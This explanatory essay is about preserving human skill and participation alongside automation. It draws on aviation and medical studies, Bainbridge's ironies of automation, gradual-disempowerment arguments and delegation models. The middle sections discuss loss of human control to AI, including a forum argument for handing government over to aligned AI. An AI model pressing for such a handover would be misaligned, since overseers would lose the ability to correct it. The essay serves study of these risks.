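# Keeping human skills and participation alongside automated systems by deliberate choice

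## What skill loss, dependence and participation mean

An airline pilot may watch an autopilot for hours and then have to fly by hand immediately if it disconnects. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), holds every pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of this. It also reports that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small portion of their flight time, usually just takeoff and landing.

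Many other people now work in a similar position. Automated systems (any machine or software that does part of a task a person used to do, from an autopilot to an AI agent) have taken over work in clinics, accounts departments and software firms, while people stay on to supervise, handle unusual cases and answer for the result. These people practise less than their predecessors did, and they may lose the ability to do the work, their part in it, or both. This worry is older than current AI, since Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on the "ironies of automation" dates from 1983. Some writers draw the strong conclusion that a lasting balance between people and machines will not happen unless people choose it and work to maintain it. Whether they are right depends on several separate questions of fact, which people tend to confuse when they use everyday words like "deskilling" and "reliance".

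### Losing a skill and never learning it

Skill decay is the fall in a person's unaided performance after a period without practice. Unaided performance is how well the person does the task when the automated system is not available. Any long break from practice can cause skill decay, whether the person is on parental leave for a year or a machine has taken over the task. How much a person loses depends partly on overlearning, which *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) uses to mean practice beyond the point of first mastery.

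Skill loss also depends on the kind of skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. American licensing rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but may not fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

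Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill that a person already had. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* adopts a different definition, on which clinicians undergo deskilling when they get fewer opportunities to exercise a skill. By that definition, a hospital could deskill its doctors on the day it switched on a diagnostic system, before their abilities had declined, and testing those abilities could not show otherwise. Studying whether less practice leads to worse performance requires separate terms for the two.

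Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the system did the work through which people normally learn it. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced the term alongside deskilling and "mis-skilling", which is picking up a distorted skill from faulty AI output. A junior doctor who has always had a system to propose the diagnosis has no earlier skill to return to, unlike an experienced doctor who has gone rusty and can take up practice again. Never-skilling is also harder to detect than deskilling, because there is no earlier, better performance to compare with. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. So far the field has a conceptual model of the risk, with support from outside medicine.

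Both kinds of loss can begin with cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid to reduce the thinking a task requires. A shopping list is a harmless example. The BMJ Group, a medical publisher, describes a more serious one, in which doctors rely on AI to retrieve, appraise and synthesize information. Offloading probably does the most harm when people would have learned through the effort it removes. An article from JMIR, which publishes research on digital health, explains that people have to work through information to remember it. It quotes an interviewee who sees deskilling where AI replaces that effort but "sparks of potential upskilling" where using the tool requires effort.

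### Relying on a system and depending on it

Relying on a system means using it and acting on its output. A person or organisation depends on a system when they can no longer do the work acceptably without it. A driver who follows satellite navigation every day but can still read a map relies on it without depending on it. Usage logs can show reliance, but dependence becomes apparent only when the system is gone.

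In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters who used generative AI feared that they could not do parts of their job without it. This may be dependence or lost confidence, and interviews cannot distinguish between them. The study also treats deciding when to delegate, and when to make the judgement oneself, as a professional skill that can erode like any other. If that is right, it complicates any plan to preserve skills by choice, because people could also lose the ability to choose well.

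Two further terms describe mistakes that people make while the system is running. Automation complacency means checking a system less when it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, links it to heavy workload, when operators must divide their attention between manual tasks and the automated one. Automation bias means accepting a system's output despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgement, as when a clinician drops a correct first diagnosis after an AI gives wrong advice. A fully skilled person can make either mistake on the first day with a new system, so neither is a sign of skill loss. But both make skill loss more dangerous, because someone who can no longer do a task is less able to check the system's answer.

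The fallback is the person who must do the task when the system fails or meets a case it cannot handle. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) uses an economic model of a firm and its workers to explain why this position is awkward. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs the worker's skill less often, but the worker also has fewer chances to keep it. The worker would get little fallback practice if the system never failed, and little useful output to learn from if it never worked.

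### How skill and participation come apart

Participation means that people do some of the work or make some of the decisions, whether or not a machine could. People can participate and still lose skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila, about accountants who had used an automated (non-AI) accounting system for more than a decade. They were still working as accountants when they lost access to the system, but they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

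Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, varying how much automation they could use. Only two reported ever flying without both the autopilot and the flight director (the display that shows a pilot which control inputs to make) to stay sharp. Although their daily work required little hand-flying, the pilots had mostly kept the skill. They were somewhat rusty but made few serious deviations.

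By contrast, the pilots navigated poorly without the flight management computer. They supervise this computer on every flight as it follows the planned route from one waypoint to the next, so they formally take part in navigating, but none reported practising with the older radio beacons alone. When the researchers took the computer away, four of the 16 failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing, and only one completed the exercise without a navigational error.

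Employers can widen the gap by discouraging manual work. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), from the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes how pilots have gone from flying manually to spending most of their time monitoring. Two of the nine airlines the investigators visited actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, according to PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp*.

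A rule requiring a person in the loop therefore secures participation but may secure nothing else, and a good training programme can preserve a skill in people who have no say in the work. Meaningful human control means that people have enough understanding, ability and authority over a system to direct it and answer for it, so it requires both skill and participation.

### The claim in four parts

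The case for deliberately keeping people in the work depends on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Delegation (handing a task, or a share of a run of tasks, to an automated system) reduces practice.
2. Less practice lowers unaided performance.
3. Lower unaided performance leads to more delegation.
4. Deliberate measures can stop this at a bearable cost.

Delegating a task removes occasions for what *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on physicians, lists as repetition, correction and consolidation, but it need not end practice altogether. Casner and colleagues point out that pilots can stay in practice in two ways. Many airlines let them switch systems off from time to time, and standard procedure has them shadow the computer, for example by working out the point of descent themselves. Whether people use these opportunities is an empirical question. In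 the simulator, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer running and 5% of the time without it, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigational errors (a correlation of 0.56, or about 30% of the variation). The study tested only 16 pilots, each on a single day, so it cannot settle whether inattention had worn down their skill or weaker navigators were more prone to mind-wandering.

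The claim that less practice lowers unaided performance has the longest research record. The 1971 experiment suggests that the effect will differ from task to task, so we can infer little about diagnosis from a finding about hand-flying.

Skill loss becomes self-reinforcing when weaker performance leads people to delegate more, because more delegation causes further loss. Without that step, skill might fall to a lower level and stay there. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models this mathematically. A learner's reliance on an AI depends on their relative performance, while the learner's skill improves with independent work and drifts towards a default level under delegation. The long-run risk in the model comes from the interaction between these two processes, not from AI assistance alone.

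Direct evidence for this step is thin. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, cites an airline-industry survey in which a significant number of pilots had experienced a decline in manual handling and a "subsequent over-reliance" on automation. "Subsequent" matches the order the loop requires, but people's recollections are weak evidence of which came first. A person who notices the decline can break the loop by practising more, but pilots may not notice it. *Do pilots rely too much on automated flying?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the Department of Transportation pointed to studies in which pilots tended to overestimate their manual skills. The person also often has no choice, because the employer decides what the machine does.

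The FAA advises airlines to let and encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, with the captain weighing weather, traffic and workload each time. It advises against fixed quotas of manual hours unless validated scientific evidence supports them. *Managing the Human Fallback* describes such practice as an investment, because keeping a less skilled worker engaged lowers output now and raises skill later. Such measures can also fail. In the simulator study, some pilots had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, but they coped no better with three instrument failures than pilots who had not. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers a few familiar failures and does not carry over to others.

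All four propositions could be true of a skill that nobody needs, so whether the loss matters is a fifth question, one of value as well as fact. Tsim and colleagues repeat other researchers' example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread, and who never learned to operate without it and do not need to. The example holds only if no operation has to go back to the older method. That is a question of fact, as are how often a system fails, how bad the failure is and who else could step in.

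*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* lists two favourable paths alongside the three kinds of skill failure. AI may free doctors for complex judgement and for talking to patients, or their core competence may shift from memorising to checking what the system produces. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly suggests that, with attention to virtue and judgement, people may gain humanistic skills as they lose technical ones. Whether that is a fair exchange is harder to test, because it depends on what one thinks the work is for. The exchange also relies on people being able to judge a machine's output well without being able to do the task themselves, an assumption that can be tested and may well be false.

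### Performance with the tool and without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the system running. It does not measure how well the same person would do without it. Suppose a system handles 99 cases in 100 correctly and leaves one to a human, who gets that case right 90% of the time. If the human's success rate halves to 45%, the overall success rate falls only from 99.9% to 99.45%. A manager watching the total would hardly notice, though the human fallback now fails more than half the time. Better automation can sharpen this contrast. According to slides hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

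Testing for skill loss requires taking the tool away. Asking people is less reliable. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* notes that professionals may be unaware of their own skill decay and often play it down. Natali (2025), in a review of deskilling in medicine, describes the process as gradual and often imperceptible, and finds no systematic evidence yet on how, when and for whom it occurs.

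Even a demanding test of unaided performance can't show skill loss without earlier results to compare with. Casner and colleagues switched off the automation and, without telling the pilots, also disabled the warnings that flag instrument failures. But they had no scores from earlier in the same pilots' careers. Their results therefore establish that these pilots navigated poorly without the computer, and we can reasonably infer, but not confirm, that they had once done better.

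Each kind of study has different strengths and limits. A formal model can show what follows from assumptions about practice and reliance, but not whether people behave as assumed. Experiments can identify cause and effect because the researchers decide who gets the tool, but they usually last only hours or weeks and cover a narrow task. Field studies follow people through months of real work, but other things also change during that time. A case report on an accident or outage can establish that a certain kind of failure happens and how it unfolded, but not how common it is. Surveys record what people say they do, believe and fear, and what people say about a skill they have not used in years may differ greatly from what they can do.

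## Arguments that the balance must be chosen

Four arguments for deliberately keeping people skilled and involved recur in the literature, and each faces a serious objection. Each dispute is partly about facts and partly about values, so a reader could agree with the argument on the facts and with the objection on the values, or the reverse.

### The operator who inherits the leftovers

The oldest argument comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to design them out, but still leave them every task that nobody can work out how to automate. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

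1. After automation, the operator's remaining jobs are to watch the system and to take over when something goes wrong.
2. Taking over in abnormal conditions demands more skill than ordinary running does.
3. Operators keep their skill, and their sense of what the plant is doing, by running it.
4. So automation gives people a job that only someone still running the plant could do well.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. An operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. If the readings then look wrong, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction.

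Automation also deprives operators of knowledge about the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, however skilled they are.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. In vigilance experiments, after about half an hour even highly motivated people could no longer keep their attention on a display where little happened. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator can, the operator can judge only whether its results look acceptable.

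Bainbridge also reported an early worry about never-skilling, which was that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators and later generations would not have those skills. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies this to people who supervise AI agents. He expects supervision to remain necessary because language models will probably never be free of error. That is plausible, but he acknowledges that human developers make errors too, so supervision is worthwhile only if the supervisor catches enough of the agents' errors.

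Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown, rather than a person standing ready, for plants that can shut down simply and cheaply. For failures that unfold within seconds, as some do in a pressurised-water reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Human skill matters most when a process can't simply stop, as with an aircraft in flight, and a person has time to act.

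A deeper objection comes from "The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine a man called Otto, who has a failing memory and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. Because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, they count it as part of his mind. On this view, ability should be judged by how well the person and the tool do together, so it would be odd to test Otto without his notebook, and just as odd to test a doctor without the diagnostic system.

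The record of earlier tools gives this some support. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite pooled results from more than 400,000 older adults, in which technology users had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though people with healthier minds may use more technology. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, also argue that people have always reorganised their thinking around external aids. They see the danger in unstructured delegation, where people hand over the judging of evidence without developing new habits to maintain their own judgement.

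Clark and Chalmers count a tool as part of a person's mind only if it is reliably available and easy to consult, and the person accepts what it provides without checking. Margondai and colleagues point out that people should not accept a language model's output without checking, so a person who uses one well is consulting it rather than extending their mind. The availability condition fails for Bainbridge's operator, who is in trouble because the automation is no longer available.

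How often a tool is unavailable or wrong is a question of fact, and so is whether using it weakens people. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides randomised evidence that it can, at least in the short term. If the tool never failed, the remaining question would be whether it matters what a person can do alone, which is a question of value. Bainbridge's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns systems that do fail.

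### Losing ground by keeping people in the work

A plant manager who accepted all of this could still find that rivals with fewer trained operators undercut the plant's prices. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, generalise this problem to whole economies, states and cultures. By gradual disempowerment they mean a loss of human influence that happens through many small handovers to AI, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has a similar shape:

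1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better at this work, firms and states that keep people in it will lose ground to those that don't.
3. Each will therefore replace people, although nobody has decided that people in general should lose influence.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have fewer means to make them do so.
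5. So human influence will shrink unless people deliberately protect it.

Kulveit and colleagues support the first premise with the example of "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training staff for a task and students stop studying it once people expect a machine to take it over. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary, which helps to fulfil the expectation. On this account, people could lose a skill before any machine could replace it.

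*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the end point of growing reliance on AI, where people can't separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse and have lost the skills to take back command. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, similarly predicts a tipping point at which relying on human decisions no longer makes sense, after which people gradually lose skills such as critical thinking. Pressure to rely on AI could start well before it can work alone. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. A worker who does tasks without AI to stay in practice would then lose out to a colleague who uses it.

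Competition has usually been good for people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits it with making products cheaper and favouring true and useful ideas, but warns that it may also encourage a handover to AI that erodes human control. Whether AI reverses the pattern depends on how much human work it can do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work.

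Economists' standard reason to doubt that people will run out of work is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from dividing tasks between them even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 20 contracts or answer 100 letters in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer ten letters. The machine needs six minutes to answer ten letters, and in that time it could have drafted two contracts. So a person who spends an hour on letters frees the machine to draft two more contracts, while the same person could have drafted only one. As long as machine time is scarce, someone gains by hiring the person, and no law or campaign is necessary.

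History is consistent with the view that automation need not eliminate human work. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, notes that 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for flights rose so much that the number of pilots grew. He and two colleagues also examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task, although that study predates today's language models. Brynjolfsson warns that past trends do not guarantee future ones.

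Comparative advantage is a better answer to the fear of mass unemployment than to the fear of lost skill, and the remaining work may pay little. In the example, an hour of the person's time can't be worth more than the six minutes of machine time it saves, so if machine time costs £10 an hour, the person can earn at most £1 an hour. The person also stops practising contract drafting, because they stay employed by specialising in other work. This has already happened to some extent in aviation, where there are more pilots than before the jet, but each does little flying by hand.

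*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on a forum for AI safety researchers, disputes the argument on different grounds. Even if wages disappear, some people will own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money will still decide which cultural products succeed. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would see their own loss of power coming and could agree to prevent it. The notes therefore predict that power will concentrate among a few humans. They put the chance that everyone loses power, given AI that reliably does what people want ("aligned" AI), at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration or of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, a figure they acknowledge is a guess.

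If a small group ends up owning the capital and making the decisions, everyone else still loses their part in the work and their say, so most of the argument's conclusion holds. Redistribution could keep the rest prosperous, but Kulveit and colleagues say this shifts the burden. Citizens who live on state payments depend on the state continuing to treat them well when it no longer depends on their taxes.

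Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that disempowerment scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people also organise, reinterpret what is happening to them and sometimes reverse a trend, so a slide into powerlessness without serious opposition is unlikely. Jedlička names plausible mechanisms of resistance but doesn't measure their strength, so it remains unclear whether they would outweigh competition. If they did, it would be because people had chosen to resist, so his objection undermines the claim that disempowerment is the likely outcome but not the claim that a balance depends on human decisions.

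Nobody has direct evidence yet on two factual questions: how strong the competition will be, and whether institutions would neglect people they did not need. Even if everyone agreed on the answers, they would still disagree about value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI need not disempower people, and that we must judge which forms of influence matter before we can call people disempowered. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, what matters is whether decisions are good for people and are what they would have wanted. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss if humanity can no longer direct its resources, even if living standards hold up.

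### Choosing what to build

The argument from competition takes the machines as given, but Brynjolfsson asks why engineers build them. Engineers can design AI to do what workers already do, which he calls automation, or to let workers do things they couldn't do before, which he calls augmentation. He argues that automation weakens workers' bargaining power while augmentation keeps them indispensable, and that markets reward automation more than is good for society. A society that leaves the choice to the market will therefore get too much automation. The "Turing trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can imitate a person, is the state in which people without power no longer have any way to improve their position.

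A firm can't own the knowledge in a worker's head, so if it needs that knowledge, it has to pay the worker and, to some extent, listen to them. Once the knowledge has moved into software, it can belong to someone else, who can copy and concentrate it. Workers who lose the skill then lose influence, even if the software performs perfectly.

Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why the market favours automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because humans prove that the tasks are possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into one task than to redesign the business, and labour is the largest cost in almost every company. When jobs disappear, families and communities suffer harms that do not appear in the firm's accounts. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a related argument from history, that new technology does not benefit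 people widely unless it is deliberately directed to do so.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, doubts that anyone can draw the line between automation and augmentation. The nineteenth-century knitting frame arguably augmented its operator, but it also displaced several other workers. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of putting robots behind the tills. Gonçalves replies that it is unclear whether the machines in an Amazon warehouse augment the workers or the reverse. He would rather ask who controls the technology and who receives the wealth it generates. His criticism weakens the case for favouring one type of design, but it supports the broader premise that the outcome is a choice.

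Another objection is that societies are usually right to let old skills go. Literacy presumably weakened people's powers of memorisation, but almost nobody wants to give up literacy to regain them. Maintaining obsolete skills takes time away from learning useful ones. A general policy of preservation would also protect people who already have the old skills while harming customers and newcomers.

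Brynjolfsson can accept nearly all of this. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated every job, including pottery, weaving and bloodletting. They would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pots, but nothing like modern living standards, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and new kinds of work. Greeks who had preserved all those jobs but created no new ones would have missed out on the same gains. His argument is a reason to keep people indispensable in some way, but not to preserve any particular skill.

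Whether a skill is obsolete is mostly a factual question, though it is partly a forecast, and wrongly abandoning a skill is harder to reverse than wrongly keeping it. People who keep practising a skill that turns out to be useless can stop next year, but if they stop now and turn out to need it, there may be nobody left to teach it. How to weigh total output against the bargaining power of the people who produce it is a question of value, which economic theory cannot settle.

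### Skill and a say as goods in themselves

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She concluded from this that skill matters to the people who have it. Monitoring is boring but carries great responsibility, and reducing a job to monitoring lowers workers' status at work and outside it. She also cites a preliminary study of control rooms in which operators reported a greater feeling of achievement when they had a controllable process, a well-designed interface and a rich pattern of activities. The study found only correlations, and a good automatic system could also make a process controllable, so the study is weak support for the value of manual work itself.

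These observations suggest an argument that would hold even if machines did the work perfectly. Exercising a difficult skill and sharing in the decisions that shape one's life are both part of what makes many lives go well. An employer or government that automates the work can take both away from people who did not agree to it. So people have a reason to protect skill and participation even if doing so reduces output somewhat.

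Human skills and participation in decisions need different protection. People still play chess although computers play it far better, which shows that a skill can survive as a pastime after it has lost its economic use. Participation can't survive in the same way, because a citizens' council whose decisions nobody carries out lets its members practice discussion but gives them no influence. However, people can help set a system's goals and limits without doing the work themselves, so this argument supports giving them a say over the system more firmly than it supports preserving manual practice.

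There is a strong moral objection to keeping humans in a role that a machine would perform better. Suppose human drivers cause 30 deaths over some distance, and an automated system would cause ten. A city that insists on human drivers to preserve their skill or dignity accepts 20 extra deaths among people who did not agree to the risk. Patients, passengers and defendants are in the same position whenever a machine is safer or fairer than the person it would replace. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* extends this argument to government. It calls humans selfish, close-minded and incompetent, compares some human decision-making to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and concludes that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

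Whether the machine is safer is a question of fact, but average accident rates alone can't answer it. The comparison also has to include rare cases and failures that affect every copy of a system at once. A person working with the machine is a third option, which may do better or worse than either alone. The case for handing government over to AI also assumes that people could verify that the AI was aligned before they gave up the ability to correct it.

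If the machine does prove safer, the remaining disagreement is about how much risk people may impose on others to preserve something good in their own lives. Most moral views permit very little. But practice can also be justified when it protects future victims. Teaching hospitals let trainees treat patients under supervision because otherwise there would be no experienced doctors later. This reasoning justifies practice only as far as someone will need the skill, and it favours simulators and low-risk cases wherever they teach as well as the real thing.

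### Which skills deserve upkeep

The four arguments don't justify keeping every skill, nor do the objections justify dropping them all, so someone has to decide case by case. Bainbridge thought the right solution for a plant would depend on factors such as the speed and frequency of failure and the cost of shutting down. Her list suggests first asking whether a person could act in time at all. If not, money for training would do more good if spent on better automatic protection. If so, four further questions matter.

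1. How often does the system fail, or meet a case it can't handle? If this happens every day, staff stay in practice through ordinary work. If it never happens, their practice is wasted. Special effort makes sense in between, which is why Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.
2. What does a failure cost? A system that can stop safely while everyone waits for a repair needs no human fallback.
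3. How long does relearning take, and can the failure wait that long? An accountant may have days to relearn a routine for the end of the month. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has seconds.
4. Does checking the system need the skill? People can check a calculator with a rough estimate, even if they have forgotten long division. It is less clear that anyone can check a diagnosis without being able to make one.

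One can combine the answers in a simple inequality. Let $f$ be the number of failures a year and $L$ the loss from a failure that nobody rescues. Let $r_1$ be the chance that a person rescues the situation with regular practice, and $r_0$ the chance without it. Let $n$ be the number of errors a year in the system's ordinary output, $l$ the loss from each error that slips through, and $d_1$ and $d_0$ the chances that a checker catches one with and without practice. Upkeep that costs $C$ a year pays for itself if

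$$f(r_1 - r_0)L + n(d_1 - d_0)l > C.$$

A company that values manual practice only for outages may cancel a training programme worth keeping. For example, its system might go down once every five years, at a loss of £2 million if nobody can do the work by hand. If practice raises the chance of a rescue from 40% to 90%, it saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × £2 million, or £200,000 a year, which is less than the £300,000 a year the programme costs. But the system might also make 100 ordinary errors a year, at £5,000 for each one missed. If practised staff catch 80 of them and unpractised staff catch 50, the 30 extra catches save another £150,000, which brings the total to £350,000 and makes the programme worthwhile.

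If staff can relearn the skill before the damage is done, $r_0$ is almost as high as $r_1$ and practice adds little. Bainbridge's point about knowledge of the current situation lowers $r_1$, since a well-trained person who has not been following the process may still fail. $C$ should include the harm from mistakes people make while practising on real cases. Goods such as pride in one's work are harder to quantify, but anyone who wants to include them can subtract their value from $C$, provided that other people don't bear the risk.

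The resources needed to maintain a skill also depend on how many people must have it. Friedrichsen expects a profession of "AI fixers", who would keep doing by hand the work that AI usually does and step in when the AI failed. A few such specialists could be enough where failures are local and not urgent. They would be too few if one fault disabled every copy of a widely used system at once, and they couldn't check routine output for everyone else.

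A company that bears the whole loss from a failure has a reason to do this calculation and pay for the practice itself. But patients, passengers or taxpayers often bear much of $L$, and a worker the company has paid to train may leave for a competitor that trains nobody. The company will then cut practice that is worth its cost to society, and the skill will survive only if someone else requires the practice or pays for it.

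## Mathematical models of delegation and skill

The inequality for upkeep uses two fixed numbers for the chance that a person rescues the situation, one with practice and one without. But those chances depend on how much work people hand over, which may in turn depend on how good they still are. In 2026 several groups of researchers modeled this loop with equations. The equations are useful because each conclusion follows from a few stated assumptions, which a reader can change one at a time. They can't show how fast radiologists or programmers actually lose skill.

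### Practice against decay

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi model a learner who faces a steady stream of similar tasks and delegates a share $p$ of them to an AI. The learner's skill $s$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible unaided performance. When the learner works alone, skill grows in proportion to the errors they still make, so beginners improve faster than experts. When the learner delegates, they learn nothing and their skill declines towards a default level, which Huang and Vishnoi set at zero.

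In words, skill grows with the share of tasks the learner does alone times the remaining room for improvement. It shrinks with the share delegated times current skill times a number $D$:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s(1-s)\,\big[(1-p)(1-s) - D\,p\,s\big]$$

The factor $s(1-s)$ keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near both ends. $D$ is the strength of decay relative to learning. At $D=2$, a half-skilled learner must practice on two tasks to make up for each one delegated.

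Suppose $D=2$ and the learner always delegates 30% of tasks. At a skill of 0.6, the learning term is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the decay term is 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36, so skill falls. At 0.5 the terms are 0.35 and 0.30, so skill rises. It comes to rest where the two are equal:

$$s^* = \frac{1-p}{1-p+Dp}$$

For this learner the resting level is 0.54. A rusty expert and a near-novice who both delegate 30% end up there, because with delegation fixed the starting point makes no difference in the long run. The resting level varies a great deal with $D$:

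| Share delegated | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

In this model, a hospital that makes its doctors read 20% of scans without AI preserves most of their skill if $D$ is 0.1 and almost none if $D$ is 2. To hold skill at 0.7, the doctors would have to read about 19% of scans without AI at $D=0.1$, but 82% at $D=2$. Any practice quota is therefore a guess until someone measures $D$ for that skill. $D$ probably differs between skills within a single job, as the 1971 experiment with pilots suggests.

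### When reliance follows performance

Few people delegate the same share for ever. Huang and Vishnoi suppose that learners compare their own results with the AI's and shift work towards whichever does better. If $a$ is the AI's skill and $k$ is the speed at which habits change, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p(1-p)\,\big[(1-s)^2 - (1-a)^2\big]$$

The bracketed term is the learner's squared error minus the AI's. When it is positive, the AI is doing better and delegation grows. If delegation starts at zero ($p=0$), it stays there, so the equation describes people who already use AI at least a little.

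Combining the two equations produces two stable long-run outcomes, a property called bistability. The learner either has full skill and delegates nothing, or has no skill and delegates everything. Between these outcomes is a saddle point, a state that stays constant if undisturbed but from which almost any small disturbance grows.

One can find the saddle point by asking when both equations come to rest. Delegation stops changing when the learner is exactly as good as the AI, so $s=a$. Skill stops changing when the share delegated is the one whose resting level is $a$. Solving the resting formula for that share gives

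$$p = \frac{1-a}{1-a+Da}$$

With $D=2$ and an AI of skill 0.5, the threshold delegation rate is 0.33. Suppose two learners both have a skill of 0.5, and one delegates 30% of tasks while the other delegates 36%. The first learner's skill moves towards 0.54. As it rises above the AI's, this learner delegates less, practises more and eventually reaches full skill. The second learner's skill moves towards 0.47, which is below the AI's, so this learner delegates more and eventually has no skill left.

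If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, the saddle point drops to 0.11 and both learners become dependent. Better AI makes dependence more likely because people need more skill before they see any reason to work alone. The boundary between the two outcomes is a curve through the saddle point that rises with the person's skill, so a novice can become dependent at a level of delegation from which an expert would recover.

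Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts below the AI's level may gain from using it at first, but from some point on will do worse than they would have without it. This result is limited by the model's assumption that practice alone eventually makes everyone perfect, and therefore better than any imperfect AI. The assumption doesn't hold for a doctor whose unaided accuracy levels off below the AI's.

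The eventual loss of output is also limited. A learner who has lost all skill delegates everything and so performs as well as the AI, whose squared error is only 0.04 if its skill is 0.8. The learner can no longer take over from the AI, but the model includes no outages in which anyone would need to. The low-skill outcome is therefore a serious problem only for work in which the system sometimes fails, as in Bainbridge's control rooms.

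Penalizing delegation can move the boundary back. Huang and Vishnoi add a perceived penalty to each delegated task, which could represent deliberate friction in the workflow or the learner's own self-control. With an AI of skill 0.8, a penalty of 0.21 raises the AI's apparent squared error from 0.04 to 0.25, the same as for an AI of skill 0.5. The saddle point then moves back from 11% delegation to 33%. Because the penalty makes a good tool look worse than it is, it reduces output in the short term, and a competitor who doesn't impose it will be ahead for a while.

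### Why going back is harder than adopting

People also decide whether to use AI by watching each other. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which each person either works alone and earns an amount equal to their current skill, or uses AI and earns a fixed benefit $b$ whatever their skill. Each person occasionally looks at another person chosen at random, and is more likely to copy that person's choice if it earns more. Skill rises towards 1 while people work alone and falls towards 0 while they use AI.

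Suppose everyone is an expert with a skill of 1. A lone AI user earns $b$, so AI use spreads only if $b$ is above 1.

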